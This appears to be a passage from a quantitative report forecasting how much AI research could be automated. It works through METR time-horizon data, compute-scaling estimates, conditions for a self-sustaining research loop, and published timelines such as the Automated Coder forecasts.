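To estimate k, Tadepalli took the 96 tasks in METR's suite for which METR had timed people successfully. k is one divided by the average of ln(x/h₀) over tasks longer than the threshold h₀, where x is a task's length and each task is weighted by its length. Only 15 tasks were longer than four hours, and none was longer than 18.5 hours. Moving the threshold from four hours to two lowers k from 1.31 to 0.73.

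Tadepalli needs only the rate at which the human-only share shrinks, because he is asking whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration. But his data also imply a level. In the 96 tasks, 74% of the hours belong to tasks longer than four hours. Setting B to 0.74 and h₀ to four hours gives the following shares (own arithmetic):

| Model | 50% horizon | Human-only share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 51% |
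| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 18% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 hours or more | 12% or less |
| GPT-6 Astra | About 40 hours, on the new suite | 4% |

These levels can't be right for a laboratory. According to the last row, AI could do 96% of research work, but in August Claude led 26% of the work at Anthropic, and the human authors in the shadow evaluations rejected both of the agents' papers. Slow adoption may explain part of this gap, but hardly all of it.

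It is safer to use only the slope, as with the shifted curves in the previous section, and divide today's human-only share by (new h/old h)^k. This still requires an estimate of how much the horizon lengthens as training compute grows.

### What a thousand times more compute does to the horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from a horizon that depends only on effective training compute. Its growth rate is then

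growth of h = e × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

where all growth rates are logarithmic and e is the percentage by which the horizon rises when compute rises by 1%. They estimate e by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The result is about 0.454.

With algorithms held at their 2026 level, the horizon h is proportional to C^0.454, where C is training compute. A thousandfold increase in training compute therefore multiplies the horizon by 1,000^0.454, or about 23. A 16-hour horizon becomes 368 hours, a little over nine working weeks (own arithmetic).

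Improving the algorithms as well would lengthen the horizon far more. Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute, which has grown along with training compute. In their data for OpenAI from 2018 to 2025, the horizon grew at nearly the same rate as total R&D compute, so a thousandfold rise in compute would come with a roughly thousandfold longer horizon, with the larger training run accounting for only the factor of 23.

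Tadepalli uses the same work to divide horizon growth between compute and software. With training compute growing 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improving about 3.5-fold, compute accounts for 54% of the growth and software for 46%. At that pace, training compute grows a thousandfold in 4.6 years. If 54% of horizon growth comes from compute, larger training runs would lengthen the horizon 25-fold over that period if it doubles every 196 days, and 120-fold if it doubles every 131 days (own arithmetic).

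The 25-fold figure almost matches the direct estimate of 23. The 120-fold figure divides horizon growth among its causes based on the whole period, but uses the faster growth rate since 2023. Training compute didn't grow much faster in those years, so better algorithms may account for more of the acceleration than this division implies. If e stayed at 0.454, algorithms must have improved about 16-fold a year since 2023 and would account for 65% of horizon growth (own arithmetic). That share is within Tadepalli's range of 31% to 71%, and with it the effect of larger runs would again be 23-fold.

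Even 23 may be too high, because horizons levelled off somewhat among the largest models in the two families. A fit in which e falls as compute rises matched the data slightly better than one with a constant e, though Whitfill and colleagues had data from only two families. They also inferred some horizons from other benchmarks, and ran METR's tasks on the Llama models less carefully than METR usually does. A projection to 10^30 FLOP also goes far beyond the data, as it does with Ho and colleagues' capability scale.

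The table starts from a human-only share of 62.5%, the middle of METR's range for January 2026. Its first column of results assumes that e averages 0.227 (half of 0.454) over the thousandfold increase, so the horizon lengthens only 4.8-fold (own arithmetic).

| k | Horizon 4.8 times as long | 23 times | 120 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 28% | 12% | 5% |
| 1.31 | 8% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1.87 | 3% | 0.2% | Under 0.01% |

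The technical share after a thousandfold increase is therefore between 72% and nearly 100%, and most combinations leave people with less than a tenth of the work. These results broadly agree with METR's logistic curve. Near the top of that curve, the human-only share falls in proportion to C^(−v), and here it falls in proportion to C^(−0.454k). Tadepalli's range for k corresponds to a 1/v of 1.2 to 4.2 (own arithmetic), while METR's range is 1.5 to 4.2.

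Whitfill and colleagues built their model to study what happens if compute growth slows. Using OpenAI's spending plans, in which growth slows from about 2028, they project that AI will reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Because this report forecasts the share by training compute rather than by year, such a slowdown changes only when a training run of a given size happens.

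### A benchmark is not a sample of research

The value of k depends on how METR built its task suite. A k of 1.31 means that the typical hour of long work belongs to a task of about 8.6 hours (own arithmetic). METR's research-engineering tasks have an eight-hour budget, so the estimate may reflect that budget more than the length of real projects. If the typical hour of long work in a laboratory belonged to a 40-hour task, k would be 0.43. Each doubling of the horizon would automate only 26% of the remaining work, and a 23-fold rise in the horizon would leave people with 16% of the work instead of 1% (own arithmetic).

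The definition of a task is also partly a choice. METR treats a task as work that nobody could easily divide into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour problems count as a thousand one-hour tasks. By that standard, a six-month research project might be one task or several shorter ones that a researcher could hand over separately. A laboratory could measure its own k by recording how long its projects take and how far people can split them. Weighting tasks by pay, as this forecast does, would probably make the tail heavier, because senior staff are more likely to be responsible for the longest projects.

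The measured trend also depends on which tasks METR includes. When METR replaced its old task suite, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and its estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributes the change mainly to new tasks with a slightly different spread of difficulty.

Task length is also a poor guide to which tasks a particular model can do. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. In OpenAI's November figures, agents working alone succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for systems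 that serve models to users. OpenAI concludes that the benefit from agents varies greatly across kinds of research work. A model could therefore have a long horizon in coding and a short one in choosing experiments, but Tadepalli's single threshold would count both as automated.

METR's tasks are also better specified than real work. They come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and need little outside context. Tadepalli notes that METR rates each task for "messiness" on 16 factors. The average score is 3.2, and no task scores above 8. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running a set of tests.

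The November update tested this directly with tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results fit the earlier evidence that AI lags mainly on tasks that nobody can score quickly.

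The measured task lengths may be too long or too short. METR thinks its times are probably longer than an expert would take at work, because its contractors are new to each problem. But METR also pays a bonus for speed and leaves out failed attempts, which both shorten the measured times. If the bias is the same proportion at every length, it shifts the horizon but leaves k unchanged.

### Horizons on real research tasks

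Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the benchmark badly misrepresents what AI can do inside a laboratory. He had earlier read OpenAI's September chart of success rates as showing an 80% horizon that stayed near 15 minutes in early 2026. From newer data, he puts that horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates that convert a model's general capability score into a METR horizon are 33 and 41 times as long. He finds that the gap grew between June and October.

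The success rates that OpenAI published for agents working alone can be used to check part of this. The lower half of the table shows the results of fitting a logistic curve like METR's to each month's two rates, treating the groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours (own arithmetic).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
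| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's suite, but the 80% horizon hardly moved. Agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. This supports Naam's claim about slow growth in the 80% horizon, but not a claim that progress was slow in general.

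However, the 80% figures are sensitive to small changes in the success rates, because they depend on extending the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes (own arithmetic). Naam gets his 16 minutes after raising OpenAI's success rates to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, so his unadjusted figure is lower.

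There are other reasons to doubt the 33-fold gap. METR's task lengths are based on how long the work takes people new to a problem, while a laboratory's staff know their own code. Naam cites an estimate that this familiarity alone could make a tenfold difference, which would leave a gap of about threefold. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. If they now delegate harder work, the success rates understate the models' progress.

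A constant gap would matter little for this forecast. A factor of 33, or about five doublings, would drop out of a projection that starts from today's share and uses only the growth of the horizon. If the gap grew, however, a thousandfold increase in compute would lengthen the horizon on real work by less than 23-fold.

### Why profit requires a more reliable model

A 50% success rate is enough for profit when review is cheap and reliable. In the eight-hour example from the profit test, the break-even rate was about 21%. If the reviewer misses a tenth of the bad attempts and each missed error costs $20,000, the break-even rate rises to 54%. If each costs $100,000, it rises to 84% (own arithmetic). The 50% horizon then includes many tasks that AI would do at a loss.

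A simple rule converts a horizon from one success rate to another. Tadepalli cites a model by the philosopher Toby Ord in which an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human task-time. If it has an even chance of surviving h hours, it has a one-in-four chance of surviving 2h, and in general

p = 2^(−T/h)

The longest task with a success rate of at least p is then h × log₂(1/p) long. For a 16-hour horizon and a 95% success rate, this is 16 × 0.074, or 1.2 hours.

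Measured 80% horizons are shorter than the rule predicts. The forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures for two models on its old suite:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon by the rule | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |

For Claude Mythos Preview, the rule predicts at least 5 hours, while Naam gives a measured value of 4 hours.

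The rule probably fails because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If an agent always fails on some short tasks, its average success rate on short tasks stays low even if it rarely fails on the others. METR's results for GPT-5 fit this explanation.

The error grows with the success rate. A logistic curve through GPT-5's two measured points is less steep than the rule implies. If a model with a 16-hour horizon had a curve of the same shape, the results would be as follows (own arithmetic):

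| Success rate | By the constant-failure rule | By a curve shaped like GPT-5's |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 2.9 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 65 minutes |
| 95% | 1.2 hours | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |

The bottom row is only a guess under either method. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

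Requiring a higher success rate sharply lowers the projected share. On METR's suite, Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon implied that AI could do at least 88% of the work. Its 80% horizon of 4 hours implies 26%, since tasks longer than 4 hours make up 74% of the hours (own arithmetic). Claude also led 26% of the work at Anthropic in August, but the two figures measure different things and the match is probably a coincidence.

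The constant-failure rule also limits how fast the remaining work can shrink. Doubling the horizon raises the success rate on any task from p to √p, so a 50% failure rate falls to 29%, and no failure rate can fall by more than half. If a forecaster credits each task with its success rate instead of counting it as done or not done, each doubling removes at most half of the remaining work, whatever the value of k. A 23-fold longer horizon would then cut the share left to people from 62.5% to no less than 2.7%, compared with 1% under Tadepalli's central k (own arithmetic).

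On METR's suite, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at about the same rate. If that also held for research at a laboratory, the earlier projections would apply at the stricter 80% standard too, from a lower starting share. OpenAI's figures suggest this may not hold. Between March and October, the implied 80% horizon grew only about a quarter as fast, in logarithms, as the 50% horizon. If growth from larger training runs followed the same pattern, a thousandfold increase in compute would lengthen the 80% horizon by a factor of only 2.3. A human-only share of 62.5% would then fall to 21% with k at 1.31, and to 40% with k at 0.52 (own arithmetic), so 60% to 79% would be automated. For the profitable share, this range should get at least as much weight as the near-total automation that the 50% horizon implies, even though it depends on four success rates from one company.

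## Turning a level of compute into a date

The projections so far hold algorithms at their 2026 level, so they give a share of tasks for each size of training run but no date. The share depends on the date because a run of 10^28 FLOP in 2028 will use better algorithms than a run of the same size in 2026. This effect should grow as AI does more of the research and algorithms improve faster.

### An equation for software progress

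METR's simplified timelines model, which supplied the logistic curve for AI research, describes this feedback with one equation:

S′ = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

S is software efficiency, the factor by which better algorithms multiply compute, and S′ is the rate at which S rises. The other terms are:

- L/(1 − f), the human labour on each remaining task. L is the total amount of staff work and f is the automated share. People work only on tasks that AI can't do, so when f is 90% each of those tasks gets ten times as much labour as it would without AI.
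- C, compute. METR uses the same series for research and for the size of the best model, whose effective compute is C × S.
- α and ζ, which measure how much extra labour and extra compute help. At the middle of METR's ranges, α is about 0.21 and ζ about 0.69.
- S^(1 − β), which represents ideas getting harder to find. With β at 0.65, the middle of its range, software that is already 100 times as efficient improves at a twentieth of the rate for the same effort (own arithmetic).

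The model doesn't count AI labour, because METR assumes that AI does its tasks so fast that they never hold anyone up.

In METR's forecasts, staff work (L) doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. Compute (C) grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and its growth then slows gradually from a doubling in 2030 to 25% a year in 2058. In January 2026, software efficiency was rising fivefold a year.

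The next table applies the equation with every parameter at the middle of its range. It starts from a run of 10^27 FLOP in January 2026 and assumes that compute doubles in 2029, a year for which METR gives no figure (own arithmetic).

| Training run | Date | Technical share with 2026 algorithms | Technical share with that date's algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | January 2026 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
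| 10^28 FLOP | Mid-2028 | 57% | 82% |
| 10^29 FLOP | Mid-2031 | 75% | 98% |
| 10^30 FLOP | Early 2035 | 87% | Over 99% |

The 2028 training run of 10^28 FLOP automates a larger share of research tasks than a run of 10^29 FLOP would with 2026 algorithms, because two and a half years of better algorithms make more difference here than ten times the compute.

The dates depend on which compute series the forecaster uses. If the largest runs grow 4.5-fold a year, in line with Epoch AI's long-run trend, they reach 10^30 FLOP in mid-2030 instead of early 2035. A model trained with that much compute and the algorithms of mid-2030 would automate 98% of the tasks (own arithmetic).

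A later date should also raise the share of tasks that can be automated profitably. METR assumes that training and inference become more efficient at the same rate, so each year of progress makes a task cheaper to do with AI as well as more feasible.

### Why the median is 2032

METR ran the model many times with parameters drawn from its ranges. The median simulation passes 99% automation in 2032. The note gives late 2032 in its summary and mid-2032 later on, but the difference matters little because Thomas Kwa, who wrote it and spent about 15 hours on the work, doesn't put much weight on the exact date.

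The date is most sensitive to β, the difficulty of finding new ideas, and 1/v, which sets how much effective compute it takes to automate more tasks. With β at 0.9 the median is still 2034, and the median reaches 2036 only if 1/v exceeds 3.6. With 1/v at 3.6, going from 50% to 73% automation takes 37 times as much effective compute.

In this model, the help that researchers get from AI has little effect on the date. With the inputs at the middle of their ranges, automation reaches 99% in early 2033. If AI help stayed at its January 2026 level, automation would reach 99% about nine months later (own arithmetic). The forecast therefore depends mostly on growth in compute and staff.

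Research output rises much less than labour because α, the exponent on labour, is only 0.21. Raising the automated share from 37.5% to 99% multiplies labour on the remaining tasks by 62.5, but research output by only 2.4. With the exponent of 0.55 in Greenblatt's formula, output would rise about tenfold (own arithmetic). METR found that changing labour's importance had only a modest effect on the date, but it tested values well below Greenblatt's.

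Kwa suspects that any reasonable timelines model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. This view relies too heavily on agreement among models whose builders took parameters from one another's work.

### Dates for an automated coder

The best-known dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using for coding. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).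 In a later update, the group moved its dates slightly earlier again.

The group used to get its dates by extrapolating METR's time horizon. It now admits that this method has serious weaknesses, since nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. METR points out that changing one parameter, which sets whether each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the one before, could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

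The group's preferred method now uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Its simple version assumes that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2 today, uplift minus one doubles every five months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, uplift minus one has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months (own arithmetic).

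| Coding uplift today | Doubling time of the excess | Time until uplift reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 months | 15 months |
| 2 | 5 months | 21 months |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 33 months |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 44 months |

The first row uses a doubling time that the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff. The last two rows use the two ends of a range from METR's repeat trial, and METR thinks this range is too low. All times are this report's own calculations.

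The survey evidence for the doubling time is weak. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the first figure is the median among 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean from a different survey. The group argues that if respondents exaggerated equally in both surveys, there would still be more than three doublings. But part of the rise could come from changes in who answered and how Anthropic averaged the answers.

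A third method extrapolates the leading company's revenue, and the group was surprised that all three gave similar dates. Kokotajlo takes some confidence from the agreement because he guessed the parameters before calculating the results. But the same people, with the same general expectations, chose the parameters for all three methods, so the methods aren't fully independent.

The group has also compared events with *AI 2027*, its scenario from April 2025, and estimates that they have moved at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster in the group, is more cautious. He got a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from the model, and lowered it to 60% to allow for errors and omissions in the model.

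All of these dates assume that AI companies go as fast as is technically feasible. The assumption matters more since Anthropic's chief executive called for a voluntary slowdown, with support from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, as The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

An Automated Coder could also leave a large part of AI research to people, because it does the coding, while choosing experiments and interpreting results depend on research taste. Coding makes up 28% of payroll in the invented laboratory used earlier to compare weights, so an Automated Coder could arrive there in 2028 without contradicting METR's date of 2032 for 99% of all research. The milestone also compares keeping only the engineers with keeping only the AI, so it doesn't test whether each coding task is profitable to automate.

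The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* has two later stages that METR's model lacks. In the second stage, AI improves at research taste until it matches the best human researcher. In the third, AIs improve their successors without human help. The model also limits the compute available for experiments, so better coding helps less and less once a laboratory can write experiments faster than it can run them. Better taste keeps helping, because it lets the laboratory learn more from each experiment.

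In this model, better taste alone can make each doubling of AI capabilities take less time than the last, even without more compute or better coding. This happens if taste improves faster than good experiments become hard to find. The simulations range from an explosion that takes months to one that stalls until more compute is available. Since a 2026 change, the model also accounts for the time it takes to train a new system before anyone can benefit from better software, which makes the fastest explosions less likely.

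### When the loop sustains itself

METR's model reaches 99% automation without any such explosion. Once AI does most of the work, the human-only share falls in proportion to S^(−v) if compute is fixed, so the growth rate of software is proportional to

S^(αv − β)

Growth speeds up by itself only if αv is greater than β. In the middle of METR's ranges, αv is 0.07 and β is 0.65. Even at the most favourable ends, αv is 0.23 and β is 0.3 (own arithmetic). METR chose conservative assumptions and says they rule out this acceleration. A forecast of near-total automation therefore doesn't need a self-sustaining loop.

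Tadepalli asks under what conditions the loop would sustain itself if a laboratory had a fixed number of researchers and chips. He writes the progress of AI technology, A, as

A′ = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

R is research output and δ is a constant. λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work, and β again measures how much harder ideas become to find. Better technology helps research in two ways:

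- It shrinks the human-only share, which equals A^(−μ).
- It raises output per unit of inference compute, which is proportional to A^η.

Both have to happen fast enough. The conditions are

- efficiency: λη > β
- capability: λμ > (1 − σ)β

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If only the efficiency condition holds, AI becomes very productive at its own tasks, but research waits for people to do the rest. If only the capability condition holds, AI can do more and more tasks with the same chips, so each task gets less AI labour. This second failure is easy to miss, because most discussions of automated research take plentiful AI labour for granted.

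None of these parameters can be observed directly, since nobody has a natural unit for A. Tadepalli therefore rewrites each condition as a ratio of growth rates that must exceed 1:

- efficiency returns = g_ν/g_R
- capability returns = (k × s × g_h)/((1 − σ) × g_R)

Here g_ν is the logarithmic growth rate of output per unit of inference compute, g_R that of research staff and g_h that of the time horizon. s is the share of horizon growth due to software, and k describes the tail of long tasks. Output per unit of inference compute grew at 0.92 a year and staff at 0.86, which gives efficiency returns of 1.07. With σ at 0.61, capability returns are 3.45.

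Doubling cumulative research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly above the minimum of 2 that the loop requires. Human-only tasks also limit research, and the same doubling raises that limit about 11-fold, far more than the loop requires.

The central estimates satisfy both conditions, but the efficiency condition only barely. Tadepalli repeated the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn from ranges that cover the published evidence:

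| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

He warns against reading 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs and on data from a period when people still did most of the research. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, almost twice as much as knowing everything else. An intelligence explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

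Capability returns may be lower than 3.45, which would make the capability condition less secure. Tadepalli uses the growth of the 50% horizon, but the 80% horizon implied by OpenAI's figures for real research tasks grew only about a quarter as fast. At that rate, capability returns would be 0.86 (own arithmetic), and the loop would also fail for lack of capability.

Tadepalli also cites a 2026 model by Cunningham and colleagues that separates capability from efficiency but directly measures how strongly one step in the loop responds to another. Their approach needs fewer assumptions about how research works, but it uses less historical data.

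### Compute for experiments as a limit

Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, so his conditions cannot show whether a shortage of compute for experiments would stop the loop. A laboratory with a million AI researchers and the same chips for experiments as before might end up with a long queue of untested ideas. He cites Whitfill and Wu (2025) on the possibility that experiment compute and research labour are strong complements, meaning that more of one helps little without more of the other.

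The evidence doesn't settle how strong this limit is. According to Tadepalli, estimates of how easily research labour can replace compute range from not at all to quite easily. If labour can't replace compute at all, a laboratory already limited by its chips gains nothing from automating more of its staff's work. If labour can replace compute easily, AI researchers could make up for scarce experiments by thinking longer before each one or by testing ideas on smaller models.

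A case between these extremes is simple to calculate. Suppose research output depends on labour^a × experiment compute^(1 − a). In the past both inputs grew, so some of the progress that Tadepalli credits to research labour came from extra compute. In a loop with fixed chips, that help disappears. The efficiency returns become

a × g_ν/(a × g_R + (1 − a) × g_K)

where g_K is the growth of experiment compute, and the capability returns change by the same factor. With compute growing 2.6-fold a year, as in METR's model, the results are as follows (own arithmetic):

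| Exponent on labour, a | Efficiency returns | Capability returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no role for experiment compute) | 1.07 | 3.45 |
| 0.55 (Greenblatt's formula) | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| 0.235 (middle of METR's range) | 0.23 | 0.75 |

Giving experiments even the role they have in Greenblatt's formula roughly halves both returns, and the efficiency condition then fails. Meeting it would require efficiency progress nearly twice as fast as Tadepalli's central estimate. This seems a stronger reason to doubt a self-sustaining loop than anything in his simulations. Automation could still reach a high level, since in practice laboratories keep buying chips.

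METR's assessment of Anthropic, by contrast, found no sign that limits on experiment compute, training compute, data or algorithms would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. The finding appears at length in thezvi's post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). METR isn't confident in it, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind the finding, and METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The finding also concerns a company whose supply of compute is growing, so it doesn't show what would happen if AI labour multiplied while the supply of chips stayed the same.

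### What forecasters expect

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked their small panel of experts and superforecasters whether, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That would be a threefold acceleration. A rush of spending on chips could meet this threshold even if AI did none of the research. Both groups thought this unlikely and expected any rapid acceleration to come from improvements made to models after pretraining.

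The forecasters then answered again on the assumption that AI had reached certain results:

| Assumption | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| AI beats people on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks | Little change | Little change |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | More likely than not | Some remained much more sceptical |

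The RE-Bench result would give them little new information because many already expected AI to reach it by 2027. METR concludes that AI completing month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement between the groups. The medians do move closer together, but only because the superforecasters changed their forecasts. The experts' median hardly changed, which is odd if they see such projects as important evidence. They may already have expected AI to complete such projects, or the median of eight answers may hide larger changes in individual views.

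METR calls the results suggestive at best. The experts weren't a representative sample, their answers differed by several orders of magnitude on some questions, and their explanations suggest that some understood the definitions differently. The survey also predates developments in 2026.

In a more recent survey, METR (2026) asked people how much AI raised the value of their work. Looking back, respondents estimated a factor of 1.3 for March 2025. They estimated 2 for March 2026 and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR sees tentative reasons to think these figures are too high, and its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group.

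The forecast implies a sharp slowdown compared with the AI Futures method. The factor's excess over 1 rose from 0.3 to 1 in a year, a doubling time of about seven months. The respondents' forecast for the following year implies a doubling time of more than 20 months, while Kokotajlo's five months would bring the factor to 6.3 by March 2027 (own arithmetic). Value differs from coding speed, and people who code faster may spend the time saved on less valuable work. But if the factor for the value of work reaches only 2.5 by March 2027, the steep uplift trend will look less relevant to research as a whole.

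The laboratories are more optimistic. OpenAI reports strong progress towards its March 2028 target for an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* is sceptical of that date. Companies can also use targets to recruit staff or attract investors, so a target is weaker evidence than a forecast from someone with nothing to gain.

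| Source | What happens | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, expectation from March 2025 | AI matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| OpenAI, target | An AI researcher advances deep learning and alignment | March 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, median from the first 2026 update | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland, median from the same update | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 |
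| METR, median simulation | AI does more than 99% of AI research | 2032 |
| *GATE*, median parameters | Artificial general intelligence | 2034 |
| Davidson, original parameters | Artificial general intelligence | 2040 |

The last two dates come from the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. It adds that Davidson's model, with newer data on compute and algorithms, gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

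### Forecasts against events

By November 2026, METR had found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which was faster than some careful forecasters had expected. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either.

It also fits poorly with the central case of METR's timelines model, in which software progress slows a little during 2026, from fivefold a year in January to about 4.3-fold a year by the end of the year, because ideas get harder to find faster than extra labour and compute can compensate (own arithmetic). The comparison isn't exact, since METR's assessment measured benchmark scores at one company and the model's starting rate may already include some acceleration. Still, the early evidence favours a lower β, a higher α, or both, and either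 would bring the 2032 date forward.

Twofold progress at Anthropic may be closer to a yes on the pilot survey's question than it looks, though it doesn't settle the question. The survey compares future progress with 2018 to 2024, while METR compared Anthropic's progress with March 2024 to October 2025, when progress may already have been faster. METR's time horizon has grown about 1.5 times as fast since 2023 as over the whole period from 2019, and doubling that faster pace would give roughly threefold progress (own arithmetic). But the time horizon is only a rough substitute for effective compute, and a yes would also require the pace to last two years and extend to the best models of any developer.

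The dates for automating the work itself have less support so far. Claude led only 26% of Anthropic's research in August, so Anthropic's expectation for late 2026 or early 2027 would need a very fast change. thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may have automated nearly all of it by the end of that year. His extrapolation relies on the same index as the straight-line projection to early 2028 calculated earlier, and has the same weakness.

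Naam finds that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks is growing slowly, well behind what *AI 2027* predicts. This conflicts less with METR's finding than it seems to, because AI speeds up Anthropic's staff mainly by assisting them, and assistance can improve quickly while agents remain too unreliable to work alone. For estimating the profitable share, Naam's evidence is more relevant to tasks where errors are expensive or hard to catch, and METR's to the many tasks where a person can check the result cheaply.

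## Combining the steps into a forecast with a range

To forecast the profitable share, start with the technical share of a current model, project it to a larger training run, and remove the tasks that fail the profit test. The example in this section goes from a model trained with 10^27 FLOP in 2026 to one trained with 10^30 FLOP. It first holds algorithms at their 2026 level, as the forecast requires, and then adds algorithmic progress.

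### The starting share

The example starts from a technical share of 37.5%, the midpoint of METR's range of 25% to 50% for January 2026, which makes the human-only share 62.5%. Using the midpoint is only a convention, and nobody has shown that it is more likely than either end of the range. METR suggests measuring the share instead, by collecting transcripts of real work with coding agents, judging whether each attempt succeeded, and rating its difficulty against tasks of known length.

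Other starting shares are just as defensible. At Anthropic, for example, Claude led 26% of the research in August 2026 and at least collaborated on more than 90%. But two projection methods are easier to compare when they start from the same share, because any difference in the results then comes from the methods.

### Two projections from the same start

If algorithms stay fixed, effective compute grows 1,000-fold, which raises the technical share to 87% on METR's central S-curve. For the task-length method, the estimate by Whitfill and colleagues implies a time horizon 23 times as long, and with Tadepalli's central k, the human-only share shrinks by a factor of 61.

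The second case depends on how long it takes training compute to grow 1,000-fold. If compute for the largest runs grows 4.5-fold a year, this takes 4.6 years. Whitfill and colleagues put algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year, or roughly 320-fold over that time. Together, these increase effective compute about 320,000-fold. The slow, central and fast rows use 1/v of 4.2, 2.85 and 1.5 for the S-curve, and k of 0.52, 1.31 and 1.87 for task length (own arithmetic).

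| | S-curve: technical share | S-curve: human-only share | Task length: technical share | Task length: human-only share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 algorithms, slow | 76% | 24% | 88% | 12% |
| 2026 algorithms, central | 87% | 13% | 99% | 1.0% |
| 2026 algorithms, fast | 98% | 1.6% | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Improved algorithms, slow | 92% | 7.5% | 97% | 3.1% |
| Improved algorithms, central | 98% | 1.9% | 99.97% | 0.03% |
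| Improved algorithms, fast | 99.96% | 0.04% | 99.999% | 0.001% |

Both methods project that AI could do most of the work, but they give different estimates of how much would remain for people. In the central case with 2026 algorithms, the S-curve estimate of that remainder is over twelve times the task-length estimate.

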